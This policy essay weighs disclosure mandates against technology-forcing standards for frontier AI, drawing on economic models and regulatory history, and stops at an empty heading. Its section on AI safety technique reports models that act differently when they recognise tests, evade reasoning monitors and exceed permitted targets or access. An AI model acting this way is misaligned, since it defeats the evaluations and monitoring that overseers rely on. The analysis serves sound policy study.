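# Disclosure rules or technology-forcing mandates: regulating a risk before the safety technique is proven

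## The regulator's choice when no safety method is proven

Governments usually deal with a dangerous product by ordering its makers to do something that engineers already know how to do. Seat belts are the standard example. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and in 1968, after years of debate and opposition from the car industry, the US government ordered carmakers to fit belts in all new cars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) presents this history as a success. It was an easier kind of success, because the belt already existed and worked, and anyone could check whether a car had one by looking inside.

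Other risks do not yet have a proven safety technique like the seat belt. A regulator cannot sensibly order firms to adopt an unproven technique, since the order might lock in something useless. It can instead require firms to publish what they do about the risk, in the hope that customers, rivals or officials will respond. Or it can set a standard that current technology cannot meet and leave firms to work out how to meet it.

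Lawmakers now face this choice with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require these companies to report on how they handle severe risks. It is unclear whether the reporting will make the models safer, partly because there is no agreed test of whether a model is safe.

### Four instruments

A disclosure rule is a legal duty to publish or report information, with no duty to reach a given level of safety. For example, the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 made restaurants post calorie counts on menus but did not require them to change the food. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, describe what must happen for such a rule to work. Diners must notice the number, understand it and order differently. The restaurant must then notice the change in orders and respond with lighter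 dishes. The rule can fail at any of these steps. It also matters whether firms disclose outcomes, which are measured results such as injuries or emissions, or practices, which are what they do to manage a risk, such as inspecting machines or training staff.

A technology-forcing standard requires a result that existing technology cannot achieve when the rule is made. The usual example is the limits on car exhaust that followed the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, points out that such rules contain both a criterion and a testing protocol, which together let the government accept any device that passes instead of specifying one. The US Supreme Court accepted the approach in 1976, when a power company challenged pollution limits that it had no feasible way to meet.

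Under a proof requirement, a maker may not sell a product until it has shown that the product is safe or that it works. For example, regulators judge pesticides such as weedkiller on toxicity studies before registering them. But they also grant conditional registrations and emergency exemptions, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so the burden of proof can be lighter in practice than the formal rule suggests.

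A management-based rule requires a firm to write and follow its own risk plan, and the firm largely chooses what the plan contains. Under such rules for food factories, a meat plant lists the points where contamination could get in, sets its own checks for each point and keeps records for the inspector.

These instruments differ in how much the regulator has to know. An official can order a firm to write a plan or publish its practices while knowing almost nothing about which practices work. That is a large part of the appeal of such orders when a technology is new, but it is also the obvious worry about them. A technology-forcing standard needs a target and a test, and a proof requirement needs some agreement on what counts as proof. Without that agreement, a proof requirement becomes a ban if officials are strict and a formality if they are lenient. Laws often combine these instruments,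 and the AI statutes mostly pair a duty to write a plan with a duty to publish it.

### Two kinds of immaturity

An immature technique is a safety method that nobody has yet shown to work reliably. This may be because nobody can achieve what everyone agrees would count as success, or because nobody can tell whether a firm has succeeded.

In 1970, carmakers could measure a car's exhaust emissions in a test but had no device ready that would reduce them enough. When Congress required drug companies to prove efficacy in 1962, the problem was more one of measurement. Many drugs worked, but doctors and officials were still settling what kind of trial would show which ones. Frontier AI developers in 2026 lack both a proven safety technique and a settled way to test whether one works.

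| Case | Was there a way to reach the result? | Was there a way to measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, 1970 | No device was ready | Yes, a standard exhaust test |
| Drug efficacy, 1962 | For some drugs | Partly; the trial method was still settling |
| Frontier AI safety, 2026 | No reliable method | For some known failures; no agreed test of overall safety |

A mandate to reach a result probably motivates firms only if somebody can see which of them have reached it. Disclosure rules also depend on measurement. Weil and colleagues advise policymakers to consider standards, market-based measures or bans instead "when no consensus metrics exist". That advice is hard to apply to AI, because a performance standard needs a metric even more than a disclosure rule does. Missing metrics weaken nearly all of these instruments, so a regulator has to ask which would still be useful without them.

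The distinction could also matter less than it seems. A legal demand for proof might push people to develop the necessary measurements, just as an emissions limit pushes engineers to invent. This can be checked against the histories of car exhaust and drug trials.

### AI safety technique at the end of 2026

AI developers rely mainly on three safety methods. Alignment training is the part of a model's training that shapes its conduct rather than its skills. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says on its *Alignment* page that the aim is a model that is helpful, harmless and honest. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Monitoring means checking a model while it works, usually by reading its outputs and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. A system card is the report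 a developer publishes with a model, including its safety test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers all three methods in separate chapters.

Some of the results are good. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training fixes for ten kinds of misconduct, including deception and flattery of the user. The best fixes reduced all ten significantly, and also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced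 human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse.

Some safety methods work, but it is hard to know how far their success extends. Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the insides of models, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, who deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure and contrasted them with alignment tasks that people find hard to supervise. A fix for deception as a benchmark defines it may do little about a failure that has no benchmark yet. Anthropic made the same distinction when it presented that research in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), saying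 that researchers can quantify common failures but that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

The theory is young too. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. Apollo notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject.

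Another difficulty is that models can often detect when they are being tested, which can make the results misleading. According to Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra had. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests in ten. Testers will record a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the next version recognises every test, the recorded rate will fall to zero even though the model misbehaves just as often in ordinary use.

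That makes a perfect score hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's 0% may well reflect a real improvement, but a model that recognized the test and behaved accordingly would get the same score. Mowshowitz judges that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without writing so in its reasoning. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he interprets GPT-6.2 Astra's similar alignment scores as a regression. Anthropic had encountered this problem earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts how Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on the company's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. To help with the audit before release, Lindsey's team adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran to counter its awareness of being tested. This partial remedy requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has but an outside tester usually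 lacks.

Monitoring could in principle make up for weak tests, since it covers real use. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can only catch what the model writes down, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In some tests, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading such monitors. Mowshowitz is pessimistic about the trend but grants that monitors covering both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage for now.

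Dangerous-capability tests are uncertain because nobody can ethically run the real experiment, so testers use stand-ins. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Another test, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, requires the model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. How far either test applies to a determined person with a real laboratory is a matter of judgement. Developers sometimes have to act despite this uncertainty. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

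None of this establishes that current models are dangerous. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considered most models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about later ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the opacity of models makes it hard both to rule out harmful behaviour and to find definitive evidence that the large risks exist. Regulators will not soon have proof that the models are dangerous or that they are safe.

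### Telling a race to the top from boilerplate

People who favour disclosure rules for AI often hope for a race to the top, in which firms improve their safety practices because outsiders can compare them with those of rivals. Evidence of such a race would be a change in what a firm does, not a better-written annual report. For example, a developer might start running a test that a competitor had published, or delay a release until a safeguard was ready.

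The fear is that firms will instead write boilerplate, which is so general that it would fit any firm and changes little from year to year. An example is "We rigorously assess potential risks before deployment." A useful disclosure is specific enough that an outsider could in principle show it to be false. For example, it might name the model, the test, the score and the score that would have stopped the release. The firm also updates it when the facts change.

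A firm can write a precise account of a practice it would have followed anyway, or improve a good deal while reporting only stock phrases, so studies of company reports cannot show on their own that disclosure made anyone safer. Weil and colleagues found that some transparency policies grow more effective over time while others decline into "costly and irrelevant disclosure exercises". In their account, a policy gains value when firms get a competitive advantage from disclosing, or when some group uses the information and defends the rule.

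### Publishing now in order to regulate later

Another argument for disclosure does not depend on a race to the top, because it treats the reports mainly as a source of information for the government. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier AI safety. In it, Bommasani and colleagues begin from an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, or make prevention impossible if capabilities jump suddenly. They propose policies that generate evidence: published safety practices and test results, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

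Bommasani and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify". The government relies on developers' expertise because they know their models better than anyone else does. But firms have previously hidden what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements of doubt, and ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. Someone independent therefore has to check developers' claims, and the findings help lawmakers decide whether to go further. Bommasani and colleagues say that transparency is necessary but insufficient. Their tobacco example also shows how a disclosure rule can disappoint. The first US regulation, in 1966, required only a single line of warning on the packet, and the companies had lobbied for it to prevent stronger regulation.

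*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose writers include Scott Singer (lead) and Marta Ziosi, applies the same logic to SB 53, which California passed in 2025. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify. The report says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It also records that some risks became real within a year of the law's passage, as models exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without authorisation.

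That last fact is useful to both sides. It is the kind of evidence the approach should collect, but it is also harm, or close to it, that occurred during the collection. The technology scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is easy to change, people cannot foresee why they should change it, and by the time they can, change has become slow and expensive. Bommasani and colleagues give the internet as an example. Researchers had warned about weak security for years before a student's runaway program hit 5–10% of connected machines within a day in 1988, and the weaknesses remained after the scandal. Johnson thinks Collingridge overstated the difficulty. Cars were a mature product in 1970, yet regulation helped change them far more than anyone involved had imagined.

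The lack of metrics weakens the evidence argument less than it weakens the hope for a race to the top. A shopper needs a simple number, but an official or a researcher can learn from a long and messy report if it is specific enough to check. The evidence argument does depend on warnings coming before the harm they warn of. If AI accidents grow gradually, a government that collects reports will see the small ones and can impose binding limits before the large ones. But if the first unmistakable evidence is a catastrophe, the reports will only help to explain it. Experts are badly split on the timing. Some of those Bommasani and colleagues describe put large-scale harm decades away, while others thought it possible within months. A government that starts with disclosure is therefore betting, even if it doesn't say so, that warnings will come in time.

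## Economic models of disclosure and of forced innovation

Before requiring firms to publish information, a government should ask why they don't already publish it. A well-known result in economics predicts that most firms will do so voluntarily. That result depends on conditions that descriptions of safety practices mostly don't meet, and each unmet condition suggests how a disclosure rule might affect what firms publish. In models of technology-forcing standards, the main difficulty is whether firms believe the government will enforce a rule that nobody can yet obey.

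### Unraveling

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions firms will disclose the quality of their products even when no law requires it, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and that any firm can prove its quality for free. If no firm disclosed its quality, buyers would pay each of them the average, 50. Every firm above 50 would then earn more by disclosing. A firm with a quality of 80, for example, would collect 80. Buyers who understand this will infer that the remaining silent firms lie between 0 and 50, and will pay them only 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then gain from disclosing too, and the price paid to silent firms falls to 12.5. This repeats until every firm above 0 discloses,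 and buyers correctly assume that any silent firm has a quality of 0.

If disclosure costs 10, the process stops early. Suppose all firms below some threshold *t* stay silent and buyers pay them their average, *t*/2. A firm at the threshold does equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20. Buyers therefore pay silent firms 10. A firm at 30 discloses because it keeps 20 after the cost, while a firm at 15 stays silent because it would keep only 5. As the cost rises, more firms stay silent, and at a cost of 50 no firm discloses.

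Dranove and Jin's (2010) review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reports Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 result that compulsory disclosure is socially excessive if cost is the only reason firms stay silent. In the example, a disclosure rule would make each firm in the bottom fifth, with quality below 20, spend 10 to prove something that buyers had already guessed correctly on average. But this reasoning takes quality as fixed. Without the rule, a silent firm that improved from 5 to 15 would still collect 10, so it has no reason to improve. Under the rule, its price would rise by 10. The case for the rule in this example therefore rests entirely on the race to the top it might cause.

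### Where the conditions fail for safety practices

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result. Most are reasonable for something like a car's fuel economy, but most are doubtful for an AI developer's account of how it manages severe risks.

| Condition for unraveling | Fuel economy of a car | Safety practices of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can verify the claim | Yes, by repeating the test | In part; the existence of a test is easier to check than its quality |
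| The firm knows its own quality | Yes | Only partly, since no agreed test of overall safety exists |
| Quality has a single dimension | Yes | No |
| Disclosure is free | Nearly | No; details can help rivals or attackers |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Yes, they save fuel | Only for the part of the risk that falls on them |
| Readers treat silence as bad news | Often | Doubtful |

The basic model depends most on verification. It lets a firm stay silent but not lie, and a statement such as "we take safety extremely seriously" is neither silence nor a provable lie. Milgrom's original model allows some vagueness, since a firm may report a range instead of a number. A sceptical reader assumes the lowest value in the range, so a firm that reports "between 20 and 90" is priced as if it had reported 20. A reader who applied this rule to safety reports would credit a developer only with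 the worst practice its wording allows. Boilerplate would then earn no credit, and firms would have a reason to be specific. The rule is appealing, but few people seem to apply it.

The condition that firms know their own quality is less obvious but important. If everyone knows that a firm has the information, buyers will conclude from its silence that it is hiding something. If the firm may simply not know, they can't be sure. Suppose that half of the firms in the earlier example have no test result and that buyers can't tell which half. Buyers will then pay about 41 for a silent firm's product, so any firm with a result below 41 does better by staying silent. AI developers often do not know how dangerous their models are, so a developer that hides a worrying result can easily be mistaken for one that doesn't know.

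Buyers also put only weak pressure on AI developers. A driver pays for the fuel their car wastes, but the user of a coding assistant bears only a tiny share of the harm if the same model helps someone else build a weapon. Unraveling occurs only if someone who reads the disclosures rewards safety. For catastrophic risks, that reader would more likely be an insurer, an investor worried about liability, a government customer or an employee choosing where to work.

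Even a firm with good news may choose not to disclose it. Dranove and Jin describe a model in which a firm withholds a high score because it might have to explain a lower one later. They use another model, in which disclosure alarms consumers about the whole industry, to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publish the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can lead firms to disclose bad news systematically, so readers cannot always infer that a silent firm is worse than one that has disclosed. In AI markets, selective disclosure is more likely. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) notes that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks.

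### Readers who are not suspicious enough

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people draw the conclusions that unraveling requires. Their main sessions paired 324 people, mostly undergraduates, for 45 rounds. In each round one player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose to report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If everyone reasoned as the theory assumes, senders would report every number from 2 upwards, and receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender said nothing.

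Senders reported over 90% of the 4s and 5s and over 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. Senders with a 2 did better by hiding it, because receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average when a number was hidden. In other sessions, with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers' guesses for hidden numbers averaged 3.4, while the numbers themselves averaged 2.6.

Receivers knew that senders almost never reported a 1, but they underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s, so they guessed too high when a sender reported nothing. Multiplying the stakes by ten did not reduce this mistake, nor did showing players how often everyone in their session had reported each number. Many players who strategically hid low numbers as senders still guessed too high a few rounds later as receivers. But when the experimenters told players the true number after every round, the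 mistake had almost disappeared by the last 15 rounds.

So people can learn to distrust a seller's silence if someone corrects them quickly and repeatedly. Jin and colleagues expect this to happen with products such as breakfast cereal, whose crunchiness a buyer discovers at once, but not with the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. Customers get even less feedback about precautions against an AI catastrophe. A customer who overestimates them will probably never find out, because the precautions make no difference on an ordinary day.

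This experiment is limited evidence. Professional readers, such as regulators and safety researchers at rival companies, compare many reports and have more to lose than a student who takes home about $27. Jin and colleagues also say the size of the effects is difficult to generalise to real markets.

A disclosure rule means readers no longer have to interpret a firm's silence, but it works only if the law can define what the firm must disclose. Otherwise the firm can replace silence with a vague statement, and readers have to be suspicious of vagueness instead. Jin and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which senders with middling information sometimes chose vague messages, and receivers drew the wrong conclusions from those too.

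### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

The models so far assume that the firm has its information without having to test for it. In practice it has to test, and it can decide not to. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this choice in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984), published as an article in 1985, and found that a duty to disclose test results can lead firms to test less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found.

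Suppose a firm does not know its own quality, which could be anything from 0 to 100, a test costs 5, and no law yet applies. If buyers paid 50 for an untested product, the firm could test in secret, publish any result above 50 and otherwise claim not to have tested. It would collect 75 on average half the time and 50 the other half, for an overall average of 62.5, a gain of 12.5 from a test that costs 5. Buyers can work this out, so they stop believing firms that claim not to have tested. The price of a product with no published result then unravels as before, and the firm has to test and publish.

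Suppose a law now requires firms to publish every test result they have. Buyers will believe a firm that says it has no results, because hiding one is illegal, so the firm collects 50. If it tested, it would also collect 50 on average, but the test costs 5. The firm therefore does not test, and the public has less information than it had without the law.

Stricter enforcement of disclosure rules can make firms less willing to look for information, because a firm with no results cannot be fined for withholding them. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a firm that faces detection and a fine if it withholds results. In their model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages research, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting.

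It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Developers test their models for commercial reasons, since they need to know whether the product works and an embarrassing failure after release is expensive. They are probably most tempted to skip tests that are expensive, have no commercial use and can only reveal problems, such as a long search for hidden tendencies to deceive. These tests also matter most for catastrophic risk.

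A duty to test would close the gap, but someone must then decide which tests count. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose what information to generate, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. They suggest that a planner could improve on this outcome by raising the pass mark. A regulator can do that when a test already measures the right thing, but if the technique is immature, officials may not know whether a higher mark means a safer product.

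### Effort moves to what the report covers

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described another side effect in 1991, in a model of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks draw on the same limited hours and are equally tiring per hour, the employee will spend every hour on whichever task pays best. A bonus for a measurable task therefore takes effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores drills students for the test and spends less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about the unmeasured work may do better to pay a flat wage, even though the measurement is accurate.

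The same logic applies to a firm whose customers or regulators see only part of what it does. Suppose a safety team divides ten days a month between published benchmarks and a search for failures that nobody has described yet, and overall safety depends on the product of the two. With five days on each, the product is 25. A new rule then requires disclosure of benchmark results, and the team moves to eight days on benchmarks and two on the search. Reported work rises by 60%, so an outsider who reads only the report would think safety had improved, although the product has fallen to 16.

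Dranove and Jin cite a 2008 model of product markets in which firms that must disclose one dimension of quality may invest in that dimension and cut back on others until consumers are worse off. They also describe how averages can hide rare but serious needs. A health insurer that wants a good average score from its members has reason to improve preventive care, which nearly everyone uses, and to neglect cancer care, which few members need in a given year. A report that averages over an AI model's everyday behavior could likewise lead developers to put less effort into preventing catastrophic failures.

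This argument is more about what to report than about whether to report. If the neglected dimension is also visible, the firm has less reason to neglect it. However, a firm cannot report a failure that nobody has discovered. Describing practices therefore has an advantage over reporting outcomes, since a developer can state how many days it spent looking for unknown problems even if it found none. But days are an input, and a firm that wants to look diligent can easily add more of them.

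### What rivals learn about each other

Disclosure also informs competitors, and the best-known model of competition in AI suggests that some of this information is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

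When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each must decide whether a small cut in safety is worthwhile. The cut raises its chance of winning by 1/*μ* per unit, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut only adds danger. The expected benefit and harm are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if the figure exceeds 1. Safety falls as the number of teams (*n*) or the enmity between them (*e*) increases. It rises with *μ*, because differences in skill then matter more to who wins, and teams gain less by cutting safety.

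When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader runs at safety level *s*, the second team could overtake it by running at a safety level Δ lower. Its expected payoff would then be *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. The second team stays behind as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. A leader who did not know that its rival was so close would have less reason to cut precautions.

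Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability than when they know only their own (private knowledge) or everyone's (public knowledge). Public knowledge can be more or less dangerous than private knowledge. It can reduce the risk when there is less enmity and *μ* is small, because a team that knows only that it is weak takes more risks, while a leader that can see it is well ahead takes fewer.

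The teams in the model learn about capability, so the result is not a case against disclosing safety practices. No team reveals its level of safety before the race, and no customer or official responds to one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a response to safety conduct. Developers who ignore precautions may be found out, and then nobody adopts their product and they earn nothing. If ignoring precautions earns 3 a round when undetected and taking them earns 2, ignoring them earns less on average than taking them once the chance of exposure exceeds one in three. Disclosing safety conduct raises that chance, at least if the reports are true and somebody acts on them.

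Visible safety could also help rivals cooperate. A team willing to take full precautions if its rival does the same needs a way to check that the rival is doing so. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the race but do not model them. Visibility alone does not commit either team to precautions, and a ruthless team that learns how many months its rival spends on testing also learns how much time it could gain by skipping its own.

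Real safety reports mix the two kinds of information. A dangerous-capability test shows how a developer checks its model, and the result shows how capable the model is. A regulator could in principle require developers to publish their methods and send the scores to officials in confidence. But a published safety report may add little to what competitors already know, because the leading companies advertise their models' capabilities and rivals can buy access to them. The concern about revealing capabilities to competitors is more serious for unreleased models.

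Whether competitors must race also depends on how much they lose by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing is safe with a probability of 85%, and in a safe race the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. If the countries are equal and one that races alone is sure to win, racing alone has an expected payoff of 0.85. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 1 − *W*/2. A country that expects the other to pause therefore does better by pausing too if *W* is below 0.3. People who disagree about whether AI developers can be persuaded to slow down often disagree about how large *W* is.

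### Whether firms believe in a technology-forcing standard

A technology-forcing standard depends on a threat rather than on readers. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) describes the weakness of that threat. Firms must invest long before the rule takes effect, and if they have not, enforcing it can be very costly to society. A government that has promised to ban dirty cars in five years may find in the fifth year that enforcing the ban would close the car industry. Firms can foresee this. US officials repeatedly postponed the emissions deadlines of the 1970s.

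When a firm finds a cheap way to cut pollution, a regulator who sees this has good reason to tighten the standard. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it gives firms a motive to hide progress or avoid making any. Yao (1988) applied the idea to car exhaust in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*. In that model, the industry chooses its research as a single body, the regulator does not know how much the industry could achieve, and the industry invests too little.

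Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, points out that firms in the same industry usually have different interests. A firm that innovates ahead of its rivals may want a stricter standard because they will find it more expensive to meet. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules. The oil company Unocal gave California's air regulator results showing that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, but didn't mention that it had applied for patents. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with those patents, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed them.

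In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard, firms do research, the regulator revises the standard in light of the results, and the firms then compete for customers. A monopolist that expects the revision does no research. The regulator then sets a weaker standard and achieves 83% of the possible welfare gain, compared with 98% if it could commit to the original rule. With two competing firms, it achieves 99% without commitment and 100% with it. Neither firm holds back on research, because the other could innovate and leave it facing a standard it can't afford to meet. For some pairs of unequal firms, a regulator that cannot commit gets more innovation than one that can.

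Firms' incentives to innovate can depend heavily on the wording of the rule, as a simple game shows. Two firms each decide whether to invest in a cleaner technology, and the research costs 4. If only one firm can meet the standard, it gains 7 in sales because its rival cannot comply, for a net gain of 3, while the rival loses 5. If both invest, each recovers 3 of the 4 through higher prices and has a net loss of 1. If neither invests, the government drops the rule and both stay at 0. Under the first version of the rule, the standard takes effect as soon as one firm can meet it, while under the second, the government postpones it unless both can.

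| Version of the rule | A firm's choice | If the rival abstains | If the rival invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds once one firm can comply | Invest | +3 | −1 |
| | Abstain | 0 | −5 |
| Postponed unless both can comply | Invest | −4 | −1 |
| | Abstain | 0 | 0 |

Under the first version, each firm does better by investing, whatever its rival does. It gets +3 instead of 0 if the rival abstains, and −1 instead of −5 if the rival invests. Both therefore invest and end up at −1, which is worse for them than if neither had invested. This gives them a strong motive to agree quietly not to compete, or to lobby for the second version. Under the second version, abstaining is always better, because a firm that invests alone pays 4 for a technology that the government has just made unnecessary. Neither firm invests as a result of the postponement, which may look fair to the firm that is behind.

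Most real rules lie in between. Suppose the firms believe the government will enforce the standard with probability *p* if only one of them is ready. If the rival doesn't invest, investing is the better choice when 7*p* − 4 is above 0, so *p* must exceed 57%. If the rival invests, investing is the better choice when −1 is greater than −5*p*, so *p* need only exceed 20%. Above 57% both firms invest, and below 20% neither does. Between 20% and 57%, each firm invests only if it expects the other to, so a regulator might change the outcome just by convincing one firm that the other has started work.

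*Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* uses a model to argue that, in some settings, a government does best by making regulation possible but not certain. Such a threat can be credible and require little information. This approach would suit a government that starts with disclosure and reserves the right to go further.

These models fit AI safety badly, in part because the game assumes that everyone can see which firm has met the standard. Without an agreed test of an AI model's safety, the lagging firm can dispute that anyone has complied, and the strict version of the rule becomes the lenient one.

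The other feature is how easily ideas spread. In Puller's model, the leading firm gains only if its rivals can't copy its technology. In the two-firm case, research falls to zero as the share of the technology that leaks rises from nothing to 80%. AI developers publish much of their safety research, which benefits the public but reduces the advantage they get from doing it. A disclosure rule that made firms describe their best safety methods in detail could weaken the incentive that a later technology-forcing standard would depend on.

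The ratchet effect also complicates the plan to publish now and regulate later. If a voluntary practice may become the legal minimum a year later, a cautious developer has a reason to disclose less of what it does, or to try less. A developer that is well ahead has a reason to disclose and try more, as Whirlpool did. Which motive is stronger probably depends on how costly the practice is and how far behind the competitors are.

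### What the models cannot settle

Each of these results is valid given its assumptions, but some of the effects they describe oppose each other. Disclosure rewards a firm for improving and also for neglecting whatever the report leaves out. A weak commitment to a standard stops a monopolist's research but may increase a duopolist's. We cannot determine from the algebra alone which effect is larger in a given industry. Puller declines to generalise from the numerical results because they are sensitive to the functional forms, which are hard to match to a particular industry. In the race model, halving both the enmity and *μ* reverses the ranking of private and public knowledge.

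The models also leave out much of what happens inside a firm, because they treat a developer as a single decision-maker that knows its options and maximises a payoff. In practice, a safety team may use a reporting duty to win an argument with the sales department, or may spend two months on the paperwork. Either effect could matter more than how customers respond.

In *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, Leuz and Wysocki (2015) start from the premise that the case for or against disclosure rules is not obvious in advance and depends largely on evidence about their relative costs and benefits. They find that causal evidence is still fairly rare, even for financial reporting, which researchers have studied for decades. Researchers struggle to find comparable firms that were not subject to the rule, and to separate changes in what firms report from changes in what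 they do.

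## Natural experiments: what happened to safety after firms had to report

Disclosure rules sometimes create natural experiments by accident. A rule may cover one county but not its neighbours, or listed companies but not private ones. Researchers can then use the firms it doesn't cover to estimate what would have happened without it.

Since 1998, US water suppliers with more than 500 customers have had to publish an annual report on their water quality, while smaller ones need only provide it on request. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, matched suppliers above that threshold with similar ones below it. After the rule took effect, the larger suppliers averaged 0.023 fewer health violations a year, while the matched smaller suppliers averaged 0.016 more. If both groups would otherwise have had the same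 increase, the publication requirement prevented 0.039 violations per supplier per year, nearly a third of the larger suppliers' earlier average of 0.127.

The comparison is valid only if, without the rule, the larger suppliers would have followed the same trend as the other group. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the rule. They also run placebo tests, which apply the same calculation to a place or a year in which no rule changed. If an "effect" appears there too, the method is picking up something other than the rule.

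### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

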